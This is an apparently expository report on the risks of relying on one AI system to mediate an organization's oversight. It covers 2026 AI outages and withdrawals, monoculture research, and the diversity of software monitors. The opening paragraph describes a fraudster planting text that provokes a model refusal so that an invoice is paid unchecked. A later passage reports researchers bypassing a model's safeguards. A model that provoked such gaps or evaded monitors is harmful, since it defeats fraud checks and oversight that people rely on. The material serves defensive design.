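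A fraudster might also be able to prevent the system from giving a verdict on a particular invoice. Models refuse some requests on safety grounds, so text that provokes a refusal could leave that invoice without a verdict while the service works normally for everyone else. If the payment software treats a missing verdict as no objection, the invoice will be paid unchecked. Sending each refused case to a person prevents this, and takes little staff time as long as refusals are rare.

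### Forty-four hours a year

Availability is the share of time that a service works. A service with 99.5% availability is down for about 44 hours a year, which could be one outage of nearly two days or fifteen of about three hours each. At 99.9%, the total falls to just under nine hours.

If an organization receives 10,000 alerts a day, evenly spread, 1,250 arrive during a three-hour outage of the model that triages them. At ten minutes per alert, reading them all would take 208 hours of work, and keeping pace by hand would take about 70 analysts. A team of five would get through 90 alerts before the model came back.

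The delay also outlasts the outage. If the restored model can process 500 alerts an hour, new alerts take up 417 of that, so the backlog shrinks by only 83 an hour and takes 15 hours to clear. Including the outage, alerts run late for 18 hours, which affects 7,500 of them. With capacity for 833 an hour, the backlog would clear in three hours. Processing the most severe alerts first also helps, since an alert about a real attack at the end of the outage would otherwise wait behind more than a thousand false alarms.

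### Three services in one morning

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of September 3, 2026. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) noted at the time that outages are common, but that it is unusual for all three services to go down together. Users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google had not confirmed it.

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports the companies' explanations for the outages. OpenAI blamed a routing error that kept some users out of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex from about 7:43 to 8:17 a.m. Pacific time, and later recorded a second period of errors. Anthropic attributed errors in several Claude models to an infrastructure issue that ended by 9:16 a.m. SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing center in Memphis. Some of its services were down for about three and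 a half hours, or 40% of the downtime that 99.9% availability allows in a year.

Nobody has confirmed a common cause. Three unrelated faults can coincide, and OpenAI and SpaceXAI described different kinds of fault. But SpaceXAI apologized to its "impacted compute partners", so the Memphis outage affected at least some other companies that use its computers.

The effect on mediating systems probably varied by provider. These systems usually connect through an API, the interface that lets a customer's software call a model directly. Xinhua lists APIs among the affected services for Claude and Grok, but not for OpenAI.

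### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A government order can take a model offline even when it is working normally. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that it was disabling both models for every customer. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time.

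The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a commercial model.

Some American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on June 26. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the directive. Buying it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had given customers no protection, because they also had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable it on those platforms.

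Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the blackout "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers and early adopters. The damage to oversight was probably limited, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days and the directive did not affect Anthropic's other models. An organization that had just moved its triage to Fable 5 could go back to the previous model if it had kept the old instructions and settings. If the directive had applied to a model that organizations had used for a year, more of them would have lacked a tested alternative.

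The restored model also behaved differently. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and any request it blocks goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5's safeguards deliberately block some ambiguous requests about cybersecurity, so if a team uses it to triage security alerts, Opus may handle some of them. The team should therefore rerun its planted test alerts before relying on a restored model.

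### The order to drop Claude

The US military had more warning before it lost Claude, but it had to replace the model permanently. On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Until recently, Claude had been the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026).

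Claude's job at the Pentagon resembled the summary role. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, compared it to a chatbot on top of existing software. Claude condensed large amounts of raw information into readable intelligence and could not launch a weapon.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that it said it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command". The Pentagon also feared a sudden loss of service. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Michael said this raised doubts about whether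 Anthropic would disable its software.

Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered a violation of fundamental rights, or for fully autonomous weapons, for which it said AI was not yet reliable enough. It said these limits concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions, and that it had no remote "kill switch". An appeals court later responded that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Any customer that stays on a fixed version to protect itself will eventually have to adopt a new one that the vendor has trained.

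Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out, and a Pentagon order of March 6 set a limit of 180 days, which ended on September 2. A source close to the defense contractor Palantir told Scientific American that installing another model is quick. The surrounding work is slower, because technicians have to disconnect each integration separately and a replacement needs security approval before it can run on a classified network. Palantir's Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, used many prompts and workflows built with Claude, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in mid-March that even starting the transition would take more than a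 month.

On September 10, Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report carried in Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). The replacement had taken about seven months, and Claude remained available for much of that time. If it had become unavailable overnight, as Fable 5 did, the military might have had no approved model on its classified networks for weeks.

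Michael conceded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. Lockheed Martin, which also had to drop Claude, predicted in the first week that it would see little disruption because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models.

The courts have split over the ban. On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the government-wide ban and one of the two supply-chain designations, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority cited the prospect of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The dissenting judge argued that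 the law did not cover a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request and called the Pentagon's stated security reasons a pretext (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). On November 20, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remains in effect for now.

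The order to stop using the system came from the Pentagon's own side, although the Pentagon had feared that its supplier would cut it off. A company can also lose the AI system that mediates its oversight through a contract dispute, a new law or a decision by its own management. Staff who depend on the system need a replacement whatever the cause.

### What a second supplier adds

The three events of 2026 would have defeated different backups:

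| Backup for Claude | September 3 outages | Withdrawal of Fable 5 | Order to drop Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model through a cloud company | Uncertain | No help | No help |
| Older model from Anthropic | Unreliable, because several Claude models had errors | Worked | No help |
| Another supplier's model | Depended on the supplier and the hour | Worked | Worked, once approved |

A second supplier is thus the best protection against a legal order or a dispute, which normally concerns one company. Its value during an outage depends on what the two suppliers share. If each is available 99.5% of the time and their outages are independent, both will be down together for 13 minutes a year. The formula for joint misses, with p as the share of time that each service is down, shows that a correlation of 0.1 raises this to about 4.6 hours, or 21 times as much.

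Shared data centers are one possible reason for different AI services to fail at the same time. Fortune reported in a May 2026 headline that Anthropic was renting a data center from Elon Musk, whose company also makes Grok. A customer who buys both Claude and Grok therefore can't assume that they run in separate buildings, although this doesn't establish that the Memphis outage caused Claude's errors in September. Customers who switch suppliers during an outage could also overload the service that is still working.

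An organization can ask both suppliers which data centers, power supplies and networks they depend on, though the answers may change from month to month. It can also calculate the hour-by-hour correlation between their past outages. A year of records may contain only a few outages, so finding no overlap is weak evidence that the suppliers fail independently.

On August 31, the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to its internal AI portal, which already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Three days later, the public versions of Grok and ChatGPT failed on the same morning. The portal might have been unaffected, since government versions can run on separate computers.

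A small model running on the company's own machines avoids the supplier's outages and is much harder to withdraw. Results varied widely among small models in the triage experiment described earlier, so the company has to test the model it chooses on its own alerts.

A company has to prepare a backup model before an emergency by writing its instructions, connecting it to the records, setting its thresholds and getting it through security review. Without these steps, a contract with a second supplier only lets the company start sooner on the months of work that the Pentagon faced. A company that already uses a second model to check the first has done most of this preparation. During an outage, however, no second model checks the remaining one, so the fixed rules for holding payments should become stricter.

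### When the staff have to take over

No backup covers every case, so people may have to do the work by hand for a few hours. They won't be able to do all of it. Five analysts who can read only 90 of 1,250 alerts need a way to choose the right 90 without the model, such as the detectors' own severity ratings. Approvers need the original invoices, the suppliers' phone numbers, and a list of who must approve what, all kept outside the system.

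Staff also need to know how to do the job without the model. If a fifth of a team leaves every year, only about half of the people who worked without the model will still be there after three years, and their replacements may never have closed an alert unaided. Work habits can speed up this loss of skill. One US official told Vincent that staff had to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official wanted them to learn a new skill, but people who always start with a model get little practice working without one.

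Staff who have used one model for months know which of its answers need a second look. Kahn worries that staff who switch from Claude to another model will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. By this reasoning, the people who knew the old model best may be the most likely to miss the new model's errors, because they have formed the most habits around the old one. An organization that switches to its backup model should warn staff about the errors the backup made in tests.

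A drill can test whether the manual procedure works. For half a day, the organization hides the model's verdicts from the analysts and approvers and has them work from the original records. The model keeps running, and a supervisor steps in if it flags something serious that the staff have missed. The organization plants alerts to measure how many attacks the staff catch, which gives it the human baseline that the triage studies lacked.

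The organization should occasionally disconnect the model at a quiet hour, because hiding its verdicts won't reveal whether other software depends on it. The test shows whether payments stop or go through, whether the staff's passwords still open the old tools, and how long it takes anyone to notice the outage. The delay matters because a system can fail without raising an alarm. Someone on duty also needs the authority to switch to manual work without waiting for a meeting.

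Analysts can get some practice between drills by regularly investigating a sample of closed alerts from the original records. At ten minutes per alert, an analyst who spends an hour a week on this investigates about 300 a year. This keeps the analyst familiar with the logs and with normal activity, but it doesn't give them practice in choosing 90 alerts out of 1,250 under time pressure.

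## The case against and for a single shared system

A company that can get through an outage still has to decide whether one system should mediate its oversight. Researchers have debated a similar choice for more than twenty years under the name "monoculture", which means relying on one model or system for decisions that several different ones could make. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of identical plants. Most of the debate concerns many organizations that share one piece of software or one hiring algorithm. Some of the arguments also apply to a single organization that uses one system for several checks, but others depend on competition between firms or on people being able to turn to another organization.

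### One target for attackers

In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues warned about the dominance of Microsoft Windows, which made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Computer worms such as Slammer, which copy themselves from machine to machine, spread quickly because nearly all computers had the same weaknesses, so an attack that worked on one would probably work on the next.

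The report distinguishes redundancy from diversification. A backup generator protects a hospital against a random breakdown, but an attack that defeats one computer will also defeat a spare with the same weakness. Likewise, a second copy of the manufacturer's model would keep triage running if a server broke, but the forged e-mail that fooled the first copy would probably fool the second.

Geer and colleagues also proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or a government. A similar cap would give a company's payments less protection. Suppose one model triages, routes and summarizes half the payments, and a different model handles the other half. A weakness in either model then exposes only half the payments, which limits the total loss. But each payment still depends on a single model. To protect an individual payment, the company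 has to use different systems on that payment.

Bruce Schneier, one of the report's seven authors, later found flaws in its argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he pointed out that computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, updates and settings, and that the Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Diversity also takes money and expertise, so one system set up by experts can be safer than two set up by people who know neither well. Two systems are also "little better than one", because diversity in nature protects through hundreds of varieties, and a network with two kinds of software is open to attacks on either.

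The argument about settings is weaker inside a single organization. Two companies that use the same model give it different instructions, records and thresholds, so a document that gets past one company's system may be caught by the other's. At the manufacturer, the three roles shared a model and could easily have shared its records and administrators too. The cost of expertise is still a concern inside an organization, especially for a small finance team. But as the earlier comparison of one well-guarded system with three showed, a second system makes fraud easier only if it can release payments alone.

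### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

A shared system can also do harm when nobody attacks it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own reviewer or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than the reviewers, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the reviewers make independent errors. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

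A simplified example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose one candidate is outstanding and the others are ordinary. The algorithm ranks the outstanding candidate first 80% of the time, and each firm's reviewer does so 60% of the time. Whichever method fails to recognize the candidate ranks them last. A firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate is then:

| The firm uses | The other firm uses the algorithm | The other firm uses its own reviewer |
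|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | 40% | 56% |
| Its own reviewer | 36% | 42% |

The 56%, for instance, is the average of two cases. If the firm with the algorithm chooses first, it gets the outstanding candidate 80% of the time. If it chooses second, it gets the candidate 32% of the time, because the other firm's reviewer misses them 40% of the time and the algorithm finds them in 80% of those cases.

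Each firm has a better chance of hiring the candidate with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 40% chance, compared with 42% if both had kept their reviewers. The shared algorithm gives the two firms only one chance to recognize the candidate, and it succeeds 80% of the time. Two independent reviewers both miss the candidate 16% of the time, so one of the firms hires the candidate the other 84% of the time.

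Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, for any level of reviewer accuracy, some more accurate algorithm produces this trap. The first condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The other is that a firm does better when its competitor ranks less accurately. Several standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions. But in one common model sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and in some cases a firm does better with the same ranking as its competitor. The losses in their examples are small. In one, three firms each get an average value of 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it, and in another the loss is about 4%.

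*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on the damage. If every firm chooses the source of advice that suits it best, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best possible arrangement would achieve. The proof considers the people whom the firms would have hired under that best arrangement. If those whom a competitor takes first account for at least half the value, the firms as a group already have that half. Otherwise, at least half the value is still available when each firm's turn comes, and the firms could get it by switching to the sources they would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, their total must already be at least as high.

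The trap depends on competition, so it mostly does not carry over to one organization. A company that runs two checks doesn't care which of them finds a fraud. In the example, it would use the algorithm for one check and a reviewer for the other, and together they would succeed 92% of the time. The loss of information does carry over, because a company that uses the algorithm for both checks succeeds only 80% of the time. Departments can still recreate the trap if each buys its own tool. The fraud team and the treasury may both sensibly choose the most accurate model on the market, which leaves the company relying on a single model.

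The guarantee of at least half carries over to oversight less well than the loss does. It assumes that firms are free to look for other advice, but an approver whose employer provides one summary has no such choice. It also assumes that, for any two candidates, a ranking is more likely to put them in the right order than the wrong one. This second assumption fails in the cases that a model tends to get wrong, which are the cases a fraudster looks for. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the losses have no limit if sources can violate the assumption without restriction.

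### Rejected everywhere

Other critics worry about the people a shared system judges. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an employer who rejects someone for an arbitrary reason does not normally wrong them. For example, a hiring algorithm might reject everyone from Williams College because the few Williams graduates in its training records happened to be bad employees. A graduate rejected by one employer can apply elsewhere, but if most employers use the algorithm, the graduate loses a large part of the job market. That harm needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule can't provide one. Buying from different vendors may not help, because algorithms trained on the same records can reject the same people.

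*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) turns this concern into a measure, the share of people whom every decision-maker's model gets wrong divided by the share expected if errors were independent. On census and credit records, models trained on the same sample generally had higher ratios than models trained on separate samples, even though their error rates were almost identical. Sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects. In a test with photographs, models built on a shared pretrained model had fewer failures in common than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

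In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan (the latter also co-wrote the 2021 hiring model) reply that a shared algorithm need not exclude more people. If three people apply to two firms with one job each, one of them ends up without a job however the firms rank them. If nothing is known about the rankings, sharing one also doesn't make any particular candidate more likely to miss out. A given candidate misses out in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, which is one in three either way.

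This reply holds only if the number of jobs is fixed and each job goes to a different person. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if firms instead hired everyone above a fixed score, more people would get a job under separate algorithms. They also accept that film awards, which can all go to the same actor, would probably exclude more actors if every jury used the same ranking.

Exclusion is mostly a problem between organizations. A supplier whom the manufacturer turns away can sell boxes to somebody else, and the measure used by Bommasani and colleagues is always 1 when there is only one decision-maker. But exclusion can also occur within an organization when someone appeals a decision. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 10% of valid expense claims, and an employee can appeal to a manager. If the manager works from the receipts and makes mistakes at the same rate, independently of the model, 1%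 of valid claims are rejected twice. If the manager relies on the same model's summary, up to 10% are. The reply about fixed numbers of jobs doesn't apply here, because a company has no quota of claims to approve. The Post Office's postmasters were in a similar position when they disputed Horizon's figures.

Creel and Hellman favour keeping several models of similar accuracy and picking one at random for each decision, so that no model's quirks shut the same person out every time. For fraud control, this works much worse than requiring every model to approve. If one of three models would accept a forged invoice, random selection lets it through a third of the time, and a fraudster who can try five times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If all three models must approve, the invoice never gets through because the other two reject it.

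### One system that pools everyone's information

Hedden and Raghavan also make a case for sharing. Discrimination may be easier to find in one algorithm, because the outcomes follow directly from its ranking. With many algorithms, the outcomes also depend on how the rankings interact and on which firm hires first. The same advantage applies to oversight. After losing $64,000, the manufacturer had only one model to investigate. If a set of planted alerts exposes a fault in that model, it exposes the fault for every department. Somebody still has to run the test and compare the results with records from outside the system.

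Their main argument is that a shared system can contain the separate ones, as an ensemble does when it combines several algorithms, for example by averaging their scores. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, each firm's estimate of a candidate was the candidate's true value plus random noise with a standard deviation half that of the true values. The simulations compared firms that all used one such estimate, firms that each used their own, and firms that all used the average of everybody's estimates. Each simulation ran 1,000 times, with firms hiring either one after another or simultaneously. The average produced the best hires in every case, separate estimates came a close second, and the single shared estimate was further behind. Firms with separate estimates have just as much information between them as the average does, but each hiring decision uses only a small part of it.

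The size of this benefit depends on how independent the errors are. Averaging 25 estimates with independent errors would cut the standard deviation of the noise from 0.5 to 0.1. If the errors had a correlation of 0.39, it would fall only to about 0.32, and adding more estimates would never bring it below 0.31. Hedden and Raghavan mention correlation as a reason to expect less from separate algorithms, but correlation weakens an ensemble for the same reason.

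They also doubt that ensembles are always practical. An algorithm that averaged every hiring manager's opinion would need all those managers to keep forming opinions, which might defeat its purpose. Similarly, a company that wants its system to include what the treasury would have noticed needs the treasury to keep looking at payments.

They also argue that competition will make up for what the shared system lacks, since a firm can profit from good candidates whom everyone else's algorithm overlooks. Language models may respond less to this incentive than people do. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which people learned to differ from one another when the payoffs rewarded it, while language models stayed as similar as before. In the paper's own simulated freight market, the models began in extreme agreement, but whether this lasted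 depended on the market's institutions, since prices, capacities and ratings responded to what the models did. An approvals process usually has no such price signal, and nobody at the manufacturer earns more by disagreeing with the summary.

### Options that nobody tries again

For Hedden and Raghavan, perhaps the most compelling objection is that a shared system explores less. A decision-maker learns about an option only by trying it, and a decision-maker that always picks what looks best may give up on a good option after a few unlucky results.

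In a simulation, 1,000 people chose in turn between two options with unknown success rates, each taking the option with the better record so far. In the shared version everyone saw all earlier results, and in the separate version people saw only their own group's results. The worse option ended up looking better more often in the shared version, and having more groups made this error less common. With enough people, a shared record is provably more likely to lead to this error than separate ones, whatever the true success rates are.

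Hiring forces some exploration, because two firms can't employ the same person. In a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, separate systems still produced better hires than a shared one, and an observer could learn more from those hires. An ensemble that began with everyone's information made much better hires than either, and the observer learned roughly as much as with separate systems. Hedden and Raghavan add that large online platforms already experiment deliberately, and that some exploration also happens when users have different tastes or ignore the recommendations.

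This concession applies strongly to alert triage, because once an alert is closed, no one finds out what caused it. Suppose one in ten alerts from a new rule is an attack. The first five will all be harmless 59% of the time. A model that learns from those five may close the rest and receive no further evidence about the rule. Two teams with separate alerts and separate histories would both start with five harmless ones only 35% of the time.

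An organization can correct this without buying a second system by investigating a random sample of closed alerts, which is a form of exploration. It has a stronger reason to explore than a firm in a job market does, because it keeps the benefit of checking its own closures. A firm that hires a doubtful candidate bears the cost, but its competitors also learn from the result.

### Training models to fail on different cases

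An organization with only one set of training data may still be able to produce several models that don't fail together. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study this mathematically for yes-or-no decisions. They examine the probability that every model is wrong about a particular case, and trace joint errors to either the training sample or the random choices an algorithm makes while learning.

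Splitting the data between models addresses errors that come from the sample. Models that learn from separate samples make independent errors on a given case, so the chance that all of them are wrong is the product of their individual chances. Each model sees less data, but under idealized conditions, two models that each learn from half the data have a better worst-case guarantee against joint error than one model that learns from all of it and does both jobs. This advantage grows slowly with the amount of data.

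Training again on the same data, with fresh random choices, helps only if those choices caused the errors. Cohen and colleagues show that this is largely so for an algorithm that is replicable, meaning that with the same random choices it gives the same answer on a case whichever sample it learned from. Let q be the chance that one model is wrong about the case, and ρ the chance that two samples lead to different answers when the random choices are the same. If q is below one half, the probability that k models are all wrong is at most:

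(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

This bound holds for at least a share 1 − √ρ of training samples. If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, then for at least nine in ten training samples, three models are all wrong at most 0.8% of the time. But replicable algorithms need much more data than ordinary ones, so splitting the data usually requires less of it.

Neither method can supply information that the data lack. If one case in 1,000 involves a particular kind of fraud, a training sample of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, and a sample of 5,000 has a 0.7% chance. Every model trained on a sample with no examples may miss the fraud. Cohen and colleagues warn that, for such cases, running more models gives "false security" unless their data are independent.

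Few companies train a language model from scratch. They adapt one that a supplier has trained, and the adapted versions can inherit its blind spots. Suppose any base model has a 10% chance of being unable to detect a certain fraud and otherwise always catches it. If a company uses three versions of one base model, there is a 10% chance that all three miss the fraud, even if each was adapted on a different part of the company's data. With three base models whose failures were independent, the chance would be 0.1%. In practice, models from different suppliers make correlated errors, so the benefit of using three would be smaller.

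### An ensemble on one platform

A company can reduce shared errors by buying one platform that runs several different models and combines their verdicts, but the platform is still a single point of failure. Suppose three models each miss 10% of frauds independently, and the platform blocks a payment if any of them objects. Only 0.1% of frauds get past all three. Now suppose the platform fails in 1% of fraud cases, perhaps by leaving the vendor record out of the file it gives the models, or by losing an objection. The company then misses about 1.1% of frauds, and adding ten more models would still leave it missing 1%.

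| What goes wrong | Does an ensemble on one platform help? |
|---|---|
| One model misreads the forged e-mail | Yes, if the others read it correctly and their objections count |
| Every model has the same misconception | No |
| The platform gives every model only the forged e-mail | No |
| Somebody edits the rule that combines the verdicts | No |
| The platform goes down | No |

The hiring simulations show how much an ensemble can gain from pooling information, but they don't test what happens when the pooling mechanism fails, because the average always reached the firms intact. An ensemble can reproduce the verdicts of separate systems without having their separate administrators, logs and servers.

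The company can move the final decision off the platform. Each model would fetch its own records and send its verdict straight to the payment software, which would release the money only if a fixed rule allowed it. Everything would then depend on the payment software, since some component has to release the money. But a rule that counts approvals is short enough for an auditor to read in full, and the wording of an invoice can't change how the rule counts them.

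## What diversity to require of monitors, and how to test it

A rule that counts approvals protects a company only if the monitors fail on different cases. Engineers who build software for aircraft, railways and reactors have worked on this problem for decades, because a spare copy of a program has the same faults as the original. One answer is N-version programming, which The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) traces to 1978. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a vote decides which output to use. The method assumes that teams working separately will make different mistakes.

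### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson statistically tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program, which reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the project, and each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared their outputs with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

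Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. They actually did so on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Students at both universities made these mistakes, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of them. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these mistakes.

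The Knight and Leveson experiment used short programs, mostly inexperienced programmers and only one task. Supporters of N-version programming criticized it, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. Extra versions can still help. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), groups of three programs that decided by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were less reliable than some single programs. A company that buys three monitors gets one particular group, which may be much worse than the average.

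Professional programmers produced a similarly mixed result in a 1985 experiment with a naval command system. When a built-in check rejected one version's output, a second version took over. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, report that this arrangement dealt with 165 of 222 potential failures, or 74%. The benefit was large, but much smaller than a company would have expected from multiplying the two versions' failure rates.

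### Why working separately is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let θ be the share of all the programs that people might write for a task that would fail on a particular case. It measures how difficult the case is. Two programs written separately both fail on that case with probability θ². Averaging over all the cases that the system meets gives:

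joint failure rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplying the two failure rates gives a company the squared average but leaves out the variance, which adds to that figure unless every case is equally difficult.

The formula accounts for the earlier example, in which two checks each missed 20% of a difficult half of the cases and none of the rest. The squared average miss rate and the variance are each 1%, so 2% of cases get past both checks. If one check fails, the case must belong to the difficult half, so the other check's chance of failing is 20% instead of 10%.

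Keeping AI monitors in separate conversations can't remove this kind of correlation, because it comes from the cases. But Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same population, so that the same cases are difficult for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop this assumption. If one team uses method A and the other uses method B, each method has its own pattern of difficulty:

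joint failure rate = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two

The covariance is negative when the cases that are difficult for one method tend to be easy for the other. The pair then does better than two independent monitors would. Each monitor in the following examples misses 10% of problems, and half the problems are of each type:

| Pair of monitors | Misses on type 1 | Misses on type 2 | Missed by both, overall |
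|---|---|---|---|
| Same method, uneven difficulty | 20% each | 0% each | 2% |
| Same method, even difficulty | 10% each | 10% each | 1% |
| Partly complementary methods | A 15%, B 5% | A 5%, B 15% | 0.75% |
| Fully complementary methods | A 20%, B 0% | A 0%, B 20% | 0% |

Nobody should assume that a real pair belongs in the last two rows. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application, and the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment show a positive one. Still, if two methods are equally reliable on average and different cases are difficult for each, using both is better than using either one twice.

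The condition about equal reliability matters because a less reliable monitor can make a pair worse even when it adds diversity. Suppose method A misses 10% of type 1 problems and no others, so 0.5% of all problems get past both monitors when both use A. Method B is very different, missing 20% of type 1 problems and 60% of type 2. If one monitor uses A and the other uses B, 1% of all problems get past both, twice as many as when both use A.

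The best mix of methods also depends on the voting rule. When any one monitor can stop a payment, it is best in theory to spread equally good methods as evenly as possible, so five monitors using three methods should be split two, two and one. No such rule holds for majority votes, and Littlewood and colleagues note that a panel of three with different methods can even do worse than a panel with one method.

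### What nuclear and aviation regulators require

Nuclear regulators assume that a hidden design fault can disable several safety systems at once. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) is guidance for staff who review digital control systems. Under the policy it describes, an applicant must identify such common-cause failures and show that the design prevents each one, limits the harm, or leaves only an insignificant risk. If the risk is significant and no other measure is adequate, the plant needs a diverse backup. The backup can be automatic or manual and may perform a different function, but the applicant must document why the same fault is unlikely to disable it.

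The policy also calls for control-room displays and manual controls that are independent of the digital system, unless the applicant offers an equally safe alternative. The equivalent for the manufacturer would be a screen that shows the approver the vendor record without going through the model.

Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram*, pressurized water reactors must have equipment that automatically starts the emergency water supply and stops the turbine if the normal shutdown system fails. This equipment must be diverse from, and independent of, the shutdown system, from the sensor's output to the device that carries out the action. A second model that sent its verdict through the first model's platform would fail an equivalent test for AI monitors. However, the reactor rule does not require separate sensors,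 because it applies only from the sensor's output onward. That would be a serious gap for AI monitors, because they can all be wrong when they read the same false record.

Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) reports that regulators in different countries agree on the need for diversity but accept different ways of dealing with common-cause failure.

Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *AC 25.1309-1B*, aircraft designers must assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and must ensure that no such failure is catastrophic. The guidance lists safeguards including backups, separation, failure warnings and crew procedures. According to the guidance, one of these alone is seldom adequate.

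An aircraft does not necessarily need several versions of its software. Airbus uses different programs within each aircraft in its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against this for the 777, because separating the teams would have limited conversations between software and system engineers, which help to catch mistakes in the requirements. Having several versions does not protect against those mistakes, because every team implements the same requirements.

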